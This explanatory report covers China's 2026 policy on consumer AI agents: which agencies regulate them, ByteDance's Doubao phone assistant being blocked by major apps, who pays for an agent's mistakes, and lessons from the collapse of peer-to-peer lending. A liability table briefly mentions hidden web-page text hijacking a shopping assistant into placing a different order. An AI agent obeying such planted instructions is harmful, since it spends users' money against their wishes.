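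It is less clear what happens when the user names a fund and the agent only places the order. The agent is hardly giving advice in that case, but fund sellers have to assess how much risk a client can bear. An agent could fill in the seller's questionnaire from its record of the user's chats, and the assessment would then be based on the agent's view of the client instead of the client's own answers.

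In finance, the 19 uses cover only agents that work for institutions. Item 21 supports agents that help with credit approval, fraud detection and checks for money laundering. The policy neither promotes nor forbids agents that invest for a consumer.

On 3 July 2026 CAC published for comment a draft revision of the regulation on internet information services, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), which would at least settle the order in which regulators approve such a service. Under Article 11, companies whose financial information services need a financial regulator's permit would have to get it before they seek approval from the telecoms regulator, which at national level is MIIT. Wang Limei, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that internet information services now include agents as well as apps. If regulators take the same view,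 an assistant that gives financial information could need approval from both a financial regulator and MIIT, while CAC supervised its content.

### Tasks without an owner

The final section of the Implementation Opinions makes CAC, NDRC and MIIT responsible for coordination, together with "relevant authorities". They are to refine supporting policies, form a joint working mechanism, and set up indicators to evaluate the development of agents. The section gives no deadline and no procedure for disputes. It also doesn't name a chair, though CAC is listed first, which suggests it would convene the meetings. The policy lacks the brackets that State Council documents often use to name the lead department for each task, and several of its tasks could plausibly belong to more than one agency.

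Item 4 proposes platforms for registering agents, each with a digital identity and a declaration of what it can do. CAC already runs the registers of algorithms and generative AI services. MIIT licenses the phones that carry agents, and SAMR supervises national standards. Whichever agency runs the register would know which agents exist and who made them, and could later make registration a requirement for other things.

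Item 9 proposes a system for sharing information and giving early warning about supply-chain risks, such as malicious add-ons. In the spring, CNCERT/CC, the NVDB and a body under the police ministry had all warned about add-ons for OpenClaw. Item 9 doesn't assign the system to any of them or require them to pool their reports.

Item 14 proposes voluntary credit ratings for companies, with penalties "in accordance with law" for practices such as false advertising and hiding defects. SAMR polices those practices, but the item puts industry organisations in charge of the ratings. CAC's July draft, which covers internet services in general, goes further. According to CCTV, companies that commit serious violations would go on a blacklist, and regulators could bar them from the business.

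Whoever designs the indicators may get to decide how to measure the 70 percent adoption target. NDRC might be content to count users, while CAC would have more reason to count leaks and unauthorised payments as well. A CAC official told reporters in May that the three bodies would strengthen monitoring and evaluation, but did not say which of them would do the measuring.

### Is the policy binding?

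The Implementation Opinions are a policy statement with no penalties or enforcement date, so a company cannot be fined for breaking item 6. The separate rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, as Chen reported. Some commentary mistakenly gives that date for the agent policy, which is easy to do because chat apps called their custom characters "agents".

The measures in item 11 need a legal basis outside the policy. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through an opinion, or even a formal departmental rule. That normally takes a law or a State Council regulation. Under item 11, regulators are to apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards, which indirectly reflects this limit.

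CAC and the sector regulators therefore have two main ways to make the item binding. They can attach conditions to existing licences, as a financial regulator could do with a fund seller. Or CAC can write a departmental rule that requires companies to file, and a filing is formally not a licence even if a company cannot launch without one. The July draft on internet services would become a State Council regulation, so it could create licences itself.

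According to China Policy, the lawyer Wang Xinrui expects "small-incision" legislation, narrow laws that each deal with a typical risk, because agents are changing quickly. Wang considers the policy most concrete on standards and technical foundations, such as data interfaces, trusted connections between agents and quality evaluation. Officials acted on those parts first.

### What the agencies have done since May

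On 22 May, two weeks after the policy came out, SAMR and the Standardization Administration approved eight national guidance documents, according to Han Kun Law Offices' monthly list of new rules, *新法规目录* (2026). The first, judging by its title, covers the overall architecture for connecting agents. People's Daily Online later counted seven standards in the series, so one of the eight may not belong to it.

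Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported that the new framework was meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses would adopt agents. Such guidance documents are voluntary, but MIIT based the identity codes in its November notice on this series. SAMR, which didn't sign the May policy, therefore helped write part of what MIIT now asks of phone makers.

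Industry groups acted on item 13, on self-regulation, with the data protection pact in July and the broader convention in November. The convention's founders include Douyin and Ant, which runs Alipay, according to Science and Technology Daily. Shopping agents need access to services like theirs.

MIIT's notice of 6 November has been the most demanding follow-up for consumer agents. It regulates agents after a phone goes on sale, in addition to requiring the tests beforehand. Zhou reports that a company that wants to upgrade an agent on phones already in use must draw up a plan, have experts evaluate it and consult on it before release. The company must send MIIT the plan in advance, covering timing, scale, the users affected and safeguards, according to a Shanghai Securities News report on Eastmoney. App stores may not offer a version that doesn't suit the user's phone, and must have unsafe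 agents corrected by a deadline or remove them.

Item 11 of the May policy sorts agents by use, while MIIT's notice sorts them mainly by device. A grocery assistant that comes installed on a new phone has to pass tests and a fraud assessment, even if groceries are lower-risk. If the user downloads the same assistant later, the notice's distribution rules apply to its maker, but the tests for preinstalled agents don't. The difference reflects MIIT's powers, which include licensing phones but not groceries.

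Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance for consumer technology, wants a mandatory national standard to require independent security audits for agents that connect to the network. That would turn the voluntary testing in item 12 into a condition of sale. An MIIT official told Zhou that the notice would make users trust agents more and spend more on devices.

On 19 May, TC260 also issued guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications. Like its September framework, they are not binding and cover AI in general.

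### Why three agencies signed

The CAC official presented the three signatures as a sign of agreement, with development and security supporting each other. Wang Xinrui's comments partly fit this view, since Wang thinks central coordination will save companies from duplicating one another's work. The agencies' shared target also partly fits it. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes the policy as a critical step towards 70 percent adoption. But agencies can easily agree on a text that doesn't say which of them will do what.

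The policy could also be a compromise. CAC was listed first on the document and got its role in item 11, MIIT got support for standards and devices, and NDRC got a long list of uses that could help the economy. The difficult questions, such as who runs the register, stayed open. A compromise would explain why the policy is specific about uses and vague about powers. This is hard to prove, because the drafts that ministries exchange are not public, and agencies that fully agreed might also have been vague about a technology this new.

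Geopolitechs reads the policy mainly as industrial policy, with an approach of "deploy first, govern along the way". As evidence, the policy supports domestic chips and operating systems, seeks to shape international standards, and gives only modest space to catastrophic risks. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts find the American fear of runaway agents exaggerated, because people can always cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or switch it off. Someone who believes this has less reason to want a regulator to approve every consumer agent in advance. But this assumes that somebody sets the caps, and many people who installed OpenClaw in the spring had not done so.

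Reading the policy as a compromise between agencies best explains how it divides the work, and this is compatible with reading it as industrial policy. The three agencies can agree that agents should spread and still disagree about who should control them. The follow-up so far supports this reading, since each agency has used its own tools. MIIT used its phone licences, SAMR its standards and CAC its draft on internet services. A joint rule from CAC and the financial regulators on what agents may do with a customer's savings would be good evidence that the coordination described in the policy's final section works. If CAC and MIIT each opened a register of agents, that would strongly suggest rivalry.

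## Who decides whether an agent may operate other companies' apps, and who pays when it goes wrong?

The Implementation Opinions call for agents that carry out tasks across apps, but they carry no penalties, so they can't force apps such as Taobao or WeChat to allow them. For now, each app's owner decides whether to allow agents. ByteDance tested this in December 2025 with a phone assistant that operated other companies' apps without asking them, and several of the largest apps blocked it within days. No regulator appears to have publicly ruled on the dispute since. Courts have more guidance for cases where an agent's mistake costs someone money, because the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI cases in September 2026.

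### Two ways into another company's app

If an app's owner offers an official interface, an agent can use that instead of the app's screen. The owner writes functions, such as "search products" or "create order", for outside software to use, and gives each approved partner a digital key. To buy a rice cooker, the agent sends the app's server the key, the product number and proof of the user's permission, and the server replies with an order number.

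The app's owner knows which company is calling, can limit or charge for each function, and can cancel the key. The user gets an assistant that rarely presses the wrong button, but only in apps whose owners have signed up. An owner could also leave out functions it dislikes, such as price comparison.

An agent can instead operate the screen as a person would. It takes a screenshot, a model identifies the search box and the buttons, and the agent works out where to tap. The phone's system generates a tap at that point, and the agent takes another screenshot to see what happened. It repeats this until the order is ready.

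Android normally stops one app from reading another's screen or pressing its buttons. Users can allow this through the accessibility settings, which exist mainly for people with disabilities, and a phone maker can grant broader access in the operating system. ZTE, which makes Nubia phones, gave ByteDance this broader access. Qi Yingnan of the market research firm Counterpoint told the newspaper Chongqing Shangbao that ZTE had in effect customised an operating system for Doubao.

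Screen operation can work in almost any app without prior negotiation. But the app's owner has no contract with the agent's maker and no access key to revoke, and must guess from the pattern of taps whether a person or a program is using the app. The user's assistant also sees whatever is on the screen, including messages from friends who never agreed to this. The state broadcaster CCTV said in October 2026 that screen operation is versatile but runs into security and commercial barriers, while interfaces make responsibility clear but need long negotiations.

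### What happened to the Doubao phone

ByteDance and ZTE released the Nubia M153, a prototype with the Doubao assistant, on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495). The assistant could compare prices across shopping apps and order from the cheapest. A user who asked for a bubble tea only had to confirm the payment.

WeChat began logging some users out the next day. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function on 3 December, according to the financial outlet Shenlan Caijing, while WeChat said it had taken no special action and its existing security controls had probably reacted. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to switch the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's apps followed, with Taobao, the second-hand market Xianyu and the ticket seller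 Damai among those reportedly blocking log-ins, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025).

On 5 December ByteDance restricted the assistant in finance, some games and "reward farming", in which software clicks through apps to collect points or cash. In its statement, ByteDance also defended users' lawful right to use AI, according to China Daily (2025). TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said reports that regulators had summoned the company's executives were untrue.

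The consumer version came out on 14 September 2026 with rules that ByteDance had written, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). App owners can refuse the assistant completely or restrict particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose owners had agreed.

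National Business Daily tried the NaviX Ultra when it went on sale on 16 September. The assistant could not post on the social network Xiaohongshu, order food on Meituan or shop on Taobao, though it could use ByteDance's own services.

Since the default changed on 14 October, ByteDance has been able to gradually open apps to its agent, depending on how risky it considers each one, unless the owner refuses. Owners can refuse at any time, and the owners of 151 apps had done so by 14 October, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026).

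| Owner | Apps that refused | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 65 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Qwen |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | Kuaishou, the video generator Kling |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | Meituan |
| Others | 38 | Banks, telecoms operators, DeepSeek, Kimi |

Users can still open all of these apps by hand, but the refusals remove much of the reason to buy the phone. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* notes that the apps cover most of what people do every day, from messaging to banking. In the same article, Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said the leading apps were unlikely to open their core interfaces fully because everyone involved wanted to keep control. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday, so it could still change, but as of mid-October the Doubao phone could not do the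 cross-app shopping that had made it famous.

### Security or self-interest?

App owners have good security reasons to be wary of agents. Simulated taps look like those of fraud software, which platforms spend heavily to detect. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), attributes the warnings and log-outs to this resemblance. A virus that took over the assistant would also gain its access to every open app. According to *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026), the risks differ by industry: messaging apps hold private conversations, shops handle payments and refunds, and competitive games have to keep out cheats.

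ByteDance argues that people who may press a button should be allowed to tell software to press it. Blocking agents also protects companies that already control how people reach shops and services. In SMU's *Why ByteDance’s AI phone hit wall*, Singapore Management University computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham expects agents to cut advertising revenue because people will spend less time in apps. He was surprised that ZTE had granted the permissions without app developers' consent, and suggested paid interfaces and revenue-sharing as a compromise.

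The list of refusals suggests that both security and rivalry played a part. Banks don't compete with Doubao for users' attention, so security probably explains most of their decisions. DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao are rival AI assistants, so rivalry is the more likely reason in their case. WeChat and Taobao have both reasons. None of the owners had to explain its decision.

Tencent and Alibaba don't object to agents that shop. Alibaba's Qwen took orders for bubble tea during a promotion in February 2026, and demand crashed its servers at one point, Huanqiu reports. In June WeChat began letting developers of mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, open their services to AI. JD.com, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi were in the first test group, according to Shenlan Caijing, and Tencent was also working with phone makers such as Honor on authorised access to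 some WeChat functions.

Tencent's consistent position, therefore, is that agents may use its apps through an interface it controls. This is safer than letting agents operate the screen, but it also lets Tencent admit Honor's assistant and refuse ByteDance's.

An American court has ruled provisionally on whether a user's permission is enough. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that shops for users, and in spring 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts. Toh, writing in the business publication Bamboo Works, thinks the ruling could mark the start of "dual authorization", in which an agent needs consent from both the user and the platform. The ruling has no force in China, but ByteDance's protocol voluntarily gives app owners a similar veto.

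### Four agencies, no referee

| Agency | Its part of the dispute | What it has done | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | The permissions a phone gives its assistant | Approved the NaviX Ultra; set tests for agent phones in November 2026 | Network access licence and notice |
| CAC | What the assistant reads and sends to a server | Announced filings for seven on-device AI services for phones in July 2026 | Generative AI filing |
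| SAMR | Whether blocking an assistant is unfair competition | Published standards for connecting agents; announced general antitrust plans | Voluntary standards and plans |
| People's Bank of China | Whether the user authorised the payment | No known rule specific to phone agents | General rules for payment companies |

MIIT has gone furthest, but its licence covers the phone and doesn't give the assistant a right to enter other companies' apps. The ministry intervened in a similar dispute in 2021, when it ordered platforms to stop blocking each other's links. If it now barred preinstalled agents from operating apps without the developers' agreement, it would in effect decide the current dispute in the developers' favour.

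CAC's rules are harder to apply to agents that operate a phone's screen than to most software. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle data for personal or family purposes, so it doesn't cover a user who reads a friend's message. ByteDance is not exempt if its servers process the same message, and the friend has not agreed to anything. When privacy complaints began in December 2025, ByteDance said the assistant needed the user's authorisation for sensitive permissions and didn't store screen content, according to the technology site DoNews. CAC's filing process doesn't test either claim in a live chat. In its July digest, the law firm Merits & Tree says of the seven phone services only that they have completed their filings.

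The law also gives people a right to have their personal data transferred to another company under conditions set by CAC. That helps a user who wants to move their order history from Taobao to Doubao, but it doesn't let Doubao place orders on Taobao.

SAMR is the main regulator for blocking, and both sides could use the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025. ByteDance could accuse WeChat of making its product maliciously incompatible with another company's, while WeChat could accuse ByteDance of bypassing technical protections to obtain data that WeChat lawfully holds. ByteDance's claim would probably depend on whether the blocking was malicious, and a plausible security reason could be a strong defense.

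ByteDance could also argue from antitrust law, which bars a dominant company from refusing to deal with others without good reason. To rule for ByteDance, SAMR would have to define a market, show that Tencent dominated it and reject the security defence. Such cases take so long that a phone model may be obsolete before one ends.

SAMR said on 2 December 2026 that it would regulate monopolistic conduct by platforms that use data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to their advantage. According to China News Service, its plans for the five years to 2030 include guidelines for the platform economy and research on algorithmic collusion and "lowest price online" clauses. Wang Shizhong, who heads SAMR's competition coordination department, also promised closer attention to disorderly competition in new business models. Agents would count as a new business model, though the China News Service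 report doesn't mention them.

The central bank has the least say over which agents may operate an app, but payment rules affect who loses money. It supervises Alipay and WeChat Pay, whose owners have both refused ByteDance's assistant. The National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guidance in June on AI in banking and insurance, according to Merits & Tree. Judging by its title, the guidance covers AI that banks and insurers develop and use, so it probably doesn't cover a customer's phone assistant.

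Without a ruling, ByteDance's protocol is the closest thing to a rule. CCTV compares it to robots.txt, the file that sets out which of a website's pages search engines may copy. Robots.txt also began as a voluntary convention, and it became a common standard. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told CCTV that the protocol helps platforms tell authorised agents from malicious software and makes negotiation cheaper. But it binds only ByteDance, which wrote the rules for its own product and can change them. Zheng wants the authorities to issue guidance that could lead to an industry standard.

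### What a digital identity does

The national standards that SAMR announced on 26 June 2026 deal with a different way of connecting agents. They are numbered GB/Z 185.1 to 185.7, according to *市监总局7项国标发布，AI智能体互联标准有哪些关键内容？* (凡尘百态笺, 2026). The Z marks a guidance document, the weakest kind of national standard. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, does much of the country's technical work on AI standards and probably had a large part in the drafting.

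The seven documents cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. In a purchase, the user's assistant would have an identity code, much like a car's number plate. It would look for a shop's agent, read a description of what that agent can do and prove its identity. The shop's agent would then check stock and create the order with its own tools, so the purchase would not require reading a screen.

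This only works if the shop has an agent and lets it answer, and the standards require neither. The identity code could even make refusal easier, because an app's owner could block one company's assistant precisely instead of guessing from suspicious taps. But it would also make security a less convincing excuse, since the owner would know who was calling and whom to hold responsible.

The standard for agents' identity codes may become mandatory. Winston Ma's *The Agent's Architecture* (2026) reports that it later will, and that Haidian, Beijing's technology district, is the first pilot zone. Cao describes the aim as a single identity system for all AI agents. A mandatory code would put a duty on the agent's maker, but it would take a separate order to make other companies open their apps to the agent.

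### Who pays for the wrong rice cooker

Suppose the assistant gains access to a shopping app and orders a one-litre rice cooker for 450 yuan, when the user asked for a three-litre one for less than 300. The shop can normally treat the order as the user's, because under the E-Commerce Law a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses the system. The cheapest remedy is usually to return the cooker. Consumers can return most goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason, though they generally pay the postage.

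The agent itself cannot be liable. A user surnamed Liang sued a chatbot's provider for 9,999 yuan in the Hangzhou Internet Court after the chatbot gave wrong information about a university campus and then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that AI has no legal personality and cannot express legal intent, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company (浙江法治报, 2026). An agent's maker could use the same reasoning if its assistant promised to refund a bad purchase.

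If the user can't return the cooker, they may try to recover the money from the assistant's provider. The main guidance on such claims is the Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion, which has 24 provisions, is a policy document for judges and so creates no new law. Under the opinion, courts should apply ordinary fault liability to harm done with AI unless a statute sets a stricter rule, so the user generally has to prove that the provider did something wrong. Judges should also consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it carried and whether the provider could have prevented the harm.

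These factors would make the provider's design choices important, because an assistant that pays by itself calls for more precautions than one that stops at the payment page. Wrong payments are also easy to guard against with a second confirmation, which the NVDB recommended for risky actions in its March advice on OpenClaw. A provider that left out this step would struggle to argue in court that the mistake was unavoidable, so ignoring an advisory could cost a company money even if the advisory carries no penalties.

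| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The user asked vaguely for "a cheap rice cooker" and got a small one | The user, who can usually return it |
| The assistant misread the size, and the user approved a summary that showed the mistake | Both the user and the provider, because the user's carelessness can reduce the provider's share |
| The assistant paid without a confirmation that its settings required | The provider |
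| Hidden text on a web page made the assistant order something else | The attacker, if anyone can find them; otherwise the provider, if it neglected known precautions |
| The seller lied about the size | The seller |

No published judgment has tested these outcomes for an agent's purchase. The user's main difficulty would be proving what went wrong, because the user sees a wrong order while the provider knows what the model read and why it tapped. ByteDance's promise not to store screen content protects privacy, but it could also leave no record of the mistake. Courts can ask a company for evidence it controls, as the opinion expressly states for copyright cases, but they cannot obtain screenshots that no longer exist. Official interfaces leave better records, because the app's server logs each request.

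The central bank's 2015 rules on online payments require payment companies to compensate customers promptly unless the company can show that the customer caused the loss. For payments from an account balance that use fewer than two forms of verification, the rules cap the daily total at 1,000 yuan and require the company to promise to cover losses in full. These rules would help someone whose hijacked assistant sent money to a fraudster, but would do little for the owner of the small rice cooker, who authorised a purchase and is unhappy with the choice.

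How strict the standard is also depends on how a court classifies the agent. Under Chinese law, makers of defective products are liable even if they were not careless. Legal scholar Sun Haoliang writes in Legal Daily that the opinion puts AI with a physical body, such as self-driving cars, under product liability because it can directly harm people and property. Generative AI, which mainly produces digital information, comes under the fault rule.

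A shopping agent has features of both, since it is software but can spend someone's savings. A user might argue that a phone sold with a built-in agent is a defective product. But courts would probably start from fault, the opinion's default, and a wrong purchase looks more like bad service than a dangerous device.

People who run OpenClaw would have less protection. According to People's Court Daily, developers who give away open-source code and disclose its functions and security risks may escape liability altogether. That could protect the volunteers who develop OpenClaw. A cloud company that sells a one-click version has a weaker claim to the exemption, as does a technician who charges 500 yuan to install the software.

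Like the ministries, the Supreme People's Court had to weigh innovation against safety. It chose the fault rule partly because heavy liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young, Zhao reports. But when the court's adjudication committee discussed the draft, its members also wanted to restrain the pursuit of profit by developers and make developers take more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily. Fang Jianzhong, a law professor in Hangzhou, wrote in Guangming Daily that the standard for judging fault and the limits of the open-source exemption still need to be more workable. Until courts decide some cases about agents, judges can use item 6 of the Implementation Opinions, which gives users the final say, as a description of good practice, but it contains no rule on who pays.

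## What does the collapse of peer-to-peer lending show about late regulation?

China has already let one consumer technology, peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, spread for years before deciding who should regulate it. P2P websites matched savers with people and small companies that wanted loans. The first big Chinese platform opened in 2007. The number of platforms peaked at about 5,000 and had fallen to zero by mid-November 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). Three months earlier, the banking regulator put investors' unpaid claims at more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion).

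AI agents have started out in a similar way to peer-to-peer lending. Beijing has set a target for them, cities have offered money to the companies, and several agencies each cover part of what agents do. Whether agents could also be shut down completely depends on why the lending platforms were.

### How a noticeboard turned into a bank

Suppose a shopkeeper needs to borrow 50,000 yuan but can't get a bank loan. A platform checks the shopkeeper's details and posts the request, and a hundred strangers lend 500 yuan each. The shopkeeper repays them with interest, and the platform keeps a fee. If the shopkeeper defaults, the lenders bear the loss, and the platform loses only a customer.

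There was plenty of demand for peer-to-peer lending because state-owned banks lent mostly to state-owned companies and paid savers very little. Chen, Deakin and colleagues (2021), in *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation*, put interest on the platforms in 2015 at around 10 percent, about half the usual rate for informal private loans.

Most Chinese platforms soon dropped the noticeboard model. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China*, dates the change to the years after 2012, when platforms began to guarantee principal to compete for lenders. A platform that did this took on the risk of every default, and usually covered defaults from a reserve of pooled lenders' money. If new lenders stayed away or a few more borrowers defaulted, the reserve ran out and the remaining lenders rushed to withdraw. By 2016 almost all platforms worked this way and were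 in effect banks, without a bank's capital or deposit insurance. The arrangement also made fraud easier to hide, because a platform can look healthy as long as it has enough new lenders' money to pay old lenders.

### Who was in charge, and when

The table's counts for 2013, 2014 and 2016 come from *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole* by Xu, Taylor and Ren. The 2015 and 2019 counts are the banking regulator's, as reported by Caixin (2019), and the 2018 failures are from Chen and colleagues. The sources for 2020 are the South China Morning Post, Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) and Xinhua.

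| Date | What the authorities did | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Put no agency in charge | About 800 operating by the end of 2013 |
| 2014 | Offered rewards in cities such as Shenzhen | 1,575 at the end of the year |
| July 2015 | Issued joint guidelines from ten bodies | More than 3,600 in November |
| 2016 | Started a clean-up in April, issued binding rules in August | Over 310 fewer within two months of October |
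| June 2018 | Missed their own deadline for registering platforms | 243 failed between June and August |
| 2019 | Steered platforms out of the business | 427 left in October |
| 2020 | Closed the rest | 29 in August, three in early November, then none |

Official counts of the platforms don't fit together well. The regulator counted just over 3,600 in November 2015, but Guo Shuqing, then head of the banking regulator, spoke of more than 5,000 at the peak and over 10,000 in all in *FinTech developments, challenges and supervision in China* (2020). One likely reason is that platforms did not have to register with any financial regulator for nine years, so there was no reliable list.

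A lending platform could set up like any other company, and often did so as a technology consultancy. An official in Wenzhou told Chen and colleagues that even in 2015 the banking regulator knew little about what the platforms did. Meanwhile, the central government wanted more lending to small businesses and more use of the internet. In July 2015 the State Council (2015) published its "Internet Plus" plan to merge the internet with every part of the economy. The government used the same formula for AI Plus ten years later.

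Cities went further. In March 2014 Shenzhen's city government offered internet finance companies the same rewards it gave banks for opening a regional branch, if the companies paid at least 5 million yuan a year in corporate income tax. It also let them use "internet finance services" in their names.

Ten bodies issued the first national rules, the *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Healthy Development of Internet Finance*, in July 2015. Until then, many products had been in a "grey zone" without a clear supervisor, according to Borst's *China Sets the Rules for Internet Finance*. The guidelines assigned payments to the central bank, online lending to the banking regulator, crowdfunding and fund sales to the securities regulator, insurance to the insurance regulator, telecoms to MIIT, and financial information to CAC.

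The ten bodies also asked for "moderately loose" regulation and encouraged provinces to increase their support. Tian (2015), in *Internet Finance Regulation*, noted that the guidelines opened with six provisions on helping the industry, although hundreds of platforms had collapsed or vanished since 2014. The guidelines barred platforms from guaranteeing loans, which nearly all of them were doing, but left the detailed rules for later.

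Ezubao failed five months later. The platform had promised returns of 9 to 14.6 percent on projects that its managers had largely invented. It took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people, and police arrested 21 suspects, Fortune reported. Huang puts the unpaid amount at 38 billion yuan. Thousands of victims protested in the streets.

In April 2016 the State Council ordered a clean-up that was meant to finish by March 2017. Under the plan, a group led by the central bank set the overall direction, while each province handled the companies registered there and was responsible for dealing with illegal fundraising and maintaining social stability. Companies outside finance could in principle no longer use terms such as "P2P" in their names. Two years earlier, Shenzhen had invited them to advertise internet finance in their names.

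Binding rules followed in August 2016, nine years after the first big platform. The China Banking Regulatory Commission signed its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities* (2016) jointly with MIIT, the police ministry and CAC. Platforms could not take deposits or guarantee loans, and had to keep lenders' money at a bank. A person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million yuan across all platforms. For companies, the limits were 1 million and 5 million yuan.

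The measures split supervision between the banking regulator, which handled platforms' conduct, and provincial governments, which handled the platforms as institutions. Cities split it further. Under Shenzhen's draft filing rules, six city-level bodies shared responsibility for each platform, and the district government had to do the substantive review and deal with the consequences if the platform failed.

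Every platform had to file with the local finance office before it could apply for a telecoms licence. Under the national filing guidelines, existing platforms could file only after being classified in the local clean-up, which kept missing its deadlines. Platforms also needed a bank to hold their clients' money. Executives in Shenzhen told Chen and colleagues that small banks had charged 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year for this, while the big banks that met the city's new conditions wanted 1 to 2 million and were reluctant to do it. Very few platforms completed the filing.

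Lenders panicked after the June 2018 filing deadline passed. By Huang's figures, two of the platforms that failed that summer, Tangxiaoseng and Caogen, together owed about 15 billion yuan to 237,000 lenders. Protesters came to Beijing. In 2019 regulators drafted one more registration scheme, with minimum capital of 500 million yuan for national platforms, but never published it. Late that year a senior official at the banking regulator said the main goal was to wind platforms down.

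### How encouragement led to prohibition

Many lenders treated official enthusiasm for peer-to-peer lending as a guarantee, and platforms encouraged this. Jiang, Liao and Wang (2021) describe platforms whose websites advertised links to the government or state-owned companies. Ezubao's marketing also suggested that the government backed it. One executive told Chen and colleagues that Chinese investors always presumed the state would protect them as a last resort. The 2016 measures warned that filing was not a judgement of a platform's soundness, but by then millions of people had invested.

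Local governments had reasons to welcome platforms but few to check them, because tax revenue and jobs stayed in the city where a platform registered, while its lenders lived all over the country. *Business Friendliness* (2021), a study of 2,941 platforms whose owners ran off, found that 94 percent had registered outside the least business-friendly provinces. Honest platforms presumably preferred friendly provinces too, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The study's regressions are better evidence because they control for other causes of failure and still link friendliness to runaways, though the link was weaker where law enforcement was strong.

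Politics also affected when platforms failed. He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off just before major political events and more likely to do so afterwards. The pattern was stronger for platforms with political connections and in provinces whose leaders were close to Beijing. This suggests that some officials pressed platforms to hold on until the events were over, although the statistics are not direct evidence of such pressure.

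After 2016 the incentives reversed. An office that accepted a platform's filing would be held responsible if the platform collapsed, so many offices preferred that platforms register elsewhere or not at all. Xu and colleagues describe regulators pushing responsibility onto each other. Local offices also had few staff. A 2019 Reuters report in Legal Business Online counted about 300 people at the banking regulator's Shanghai branch and 16 to 39 at the city's finance bureau, which was responsible for supervising platforms. Fincera, once the biggest platform in Hebei province, said it had sent Hebei officials 200 reports and requests without getting a reply.

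*Regulation of P2P Lending* (Guo Feng, 2017) pointed out that supervision was local even though the risk was national. When a platform failed, its lenders complained to the police and petitioned in Beijing. The South China Morning Post reported that some had lost pensions and life savings. An official at the banking regulator told Reuters that mass protests were "likely to lead to the cutting-off of the whole industry".

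By 2019 the state also had little to lose by closing the industry. Annual lending had fallen to a third of its 2017 peak of 2.8 trillion yuan, and strong companies such as Lufax, backed by the insurer Ping An, were already leaving. Most victims got little from the ban. Police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan in assets by February 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). That was about a tenth of what investors were still owed in August 2020.

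### Was waiting the mistake?

Xu and colleagues criticize both the early "wait-and-see" policy and the campaign that followed. They credit the early policy with helping new payment and lending services grow, but it also led to Ponzi schemes. They compare the later campaign to whack-a-mole. Predatory loans to students spread while regulators were busy with P2P, and a wave of speculation in Bitcoin and digital tokens followed a crackdown on those loans. They would rather have regulators accept some failures and test new products in a "sandbox", where a few companies try out a service under supervision.

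Chen and colleagues put more weight on the delay. They argue that once regulators had fallen behind, telling sound platforms from Ponzi schemes would have taken too long and carried too much political risk, so closing them all was almost the only choice left. Britain, by contrast, put its platforms under the main financial conduct regulator in 2014 and kept updating the rules. But Chen and colleagues also quote a Shenzhen lawyer who doubted that a British-style sandbox would work in China, because regulators were overloaded and afraid of being blamed for failures.

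Two accounts of the collapse differ on how many platforms regulators could have saved in 2016. Huang and Wang (2021), in *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China*, attribute the collapse essentially to "regulatory dysfunction" rather than business failure, which implies that better rules could have kept many platforms alive. Huang and Pontell find that fraud was a main cause, which implies that regulators could have saved fewer of them.

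Yangguang Huang's data on 6,292 platform closures lend some support to each side. Owners ran off in 19 percent of cases, and another 6 percent ended in a fraud investigation, so about a quarter involved open or suspected fraud. In 40 percent, the owner simply closed the business. These could include honest firms that gave up under the new rules and dishonest ones that left early.

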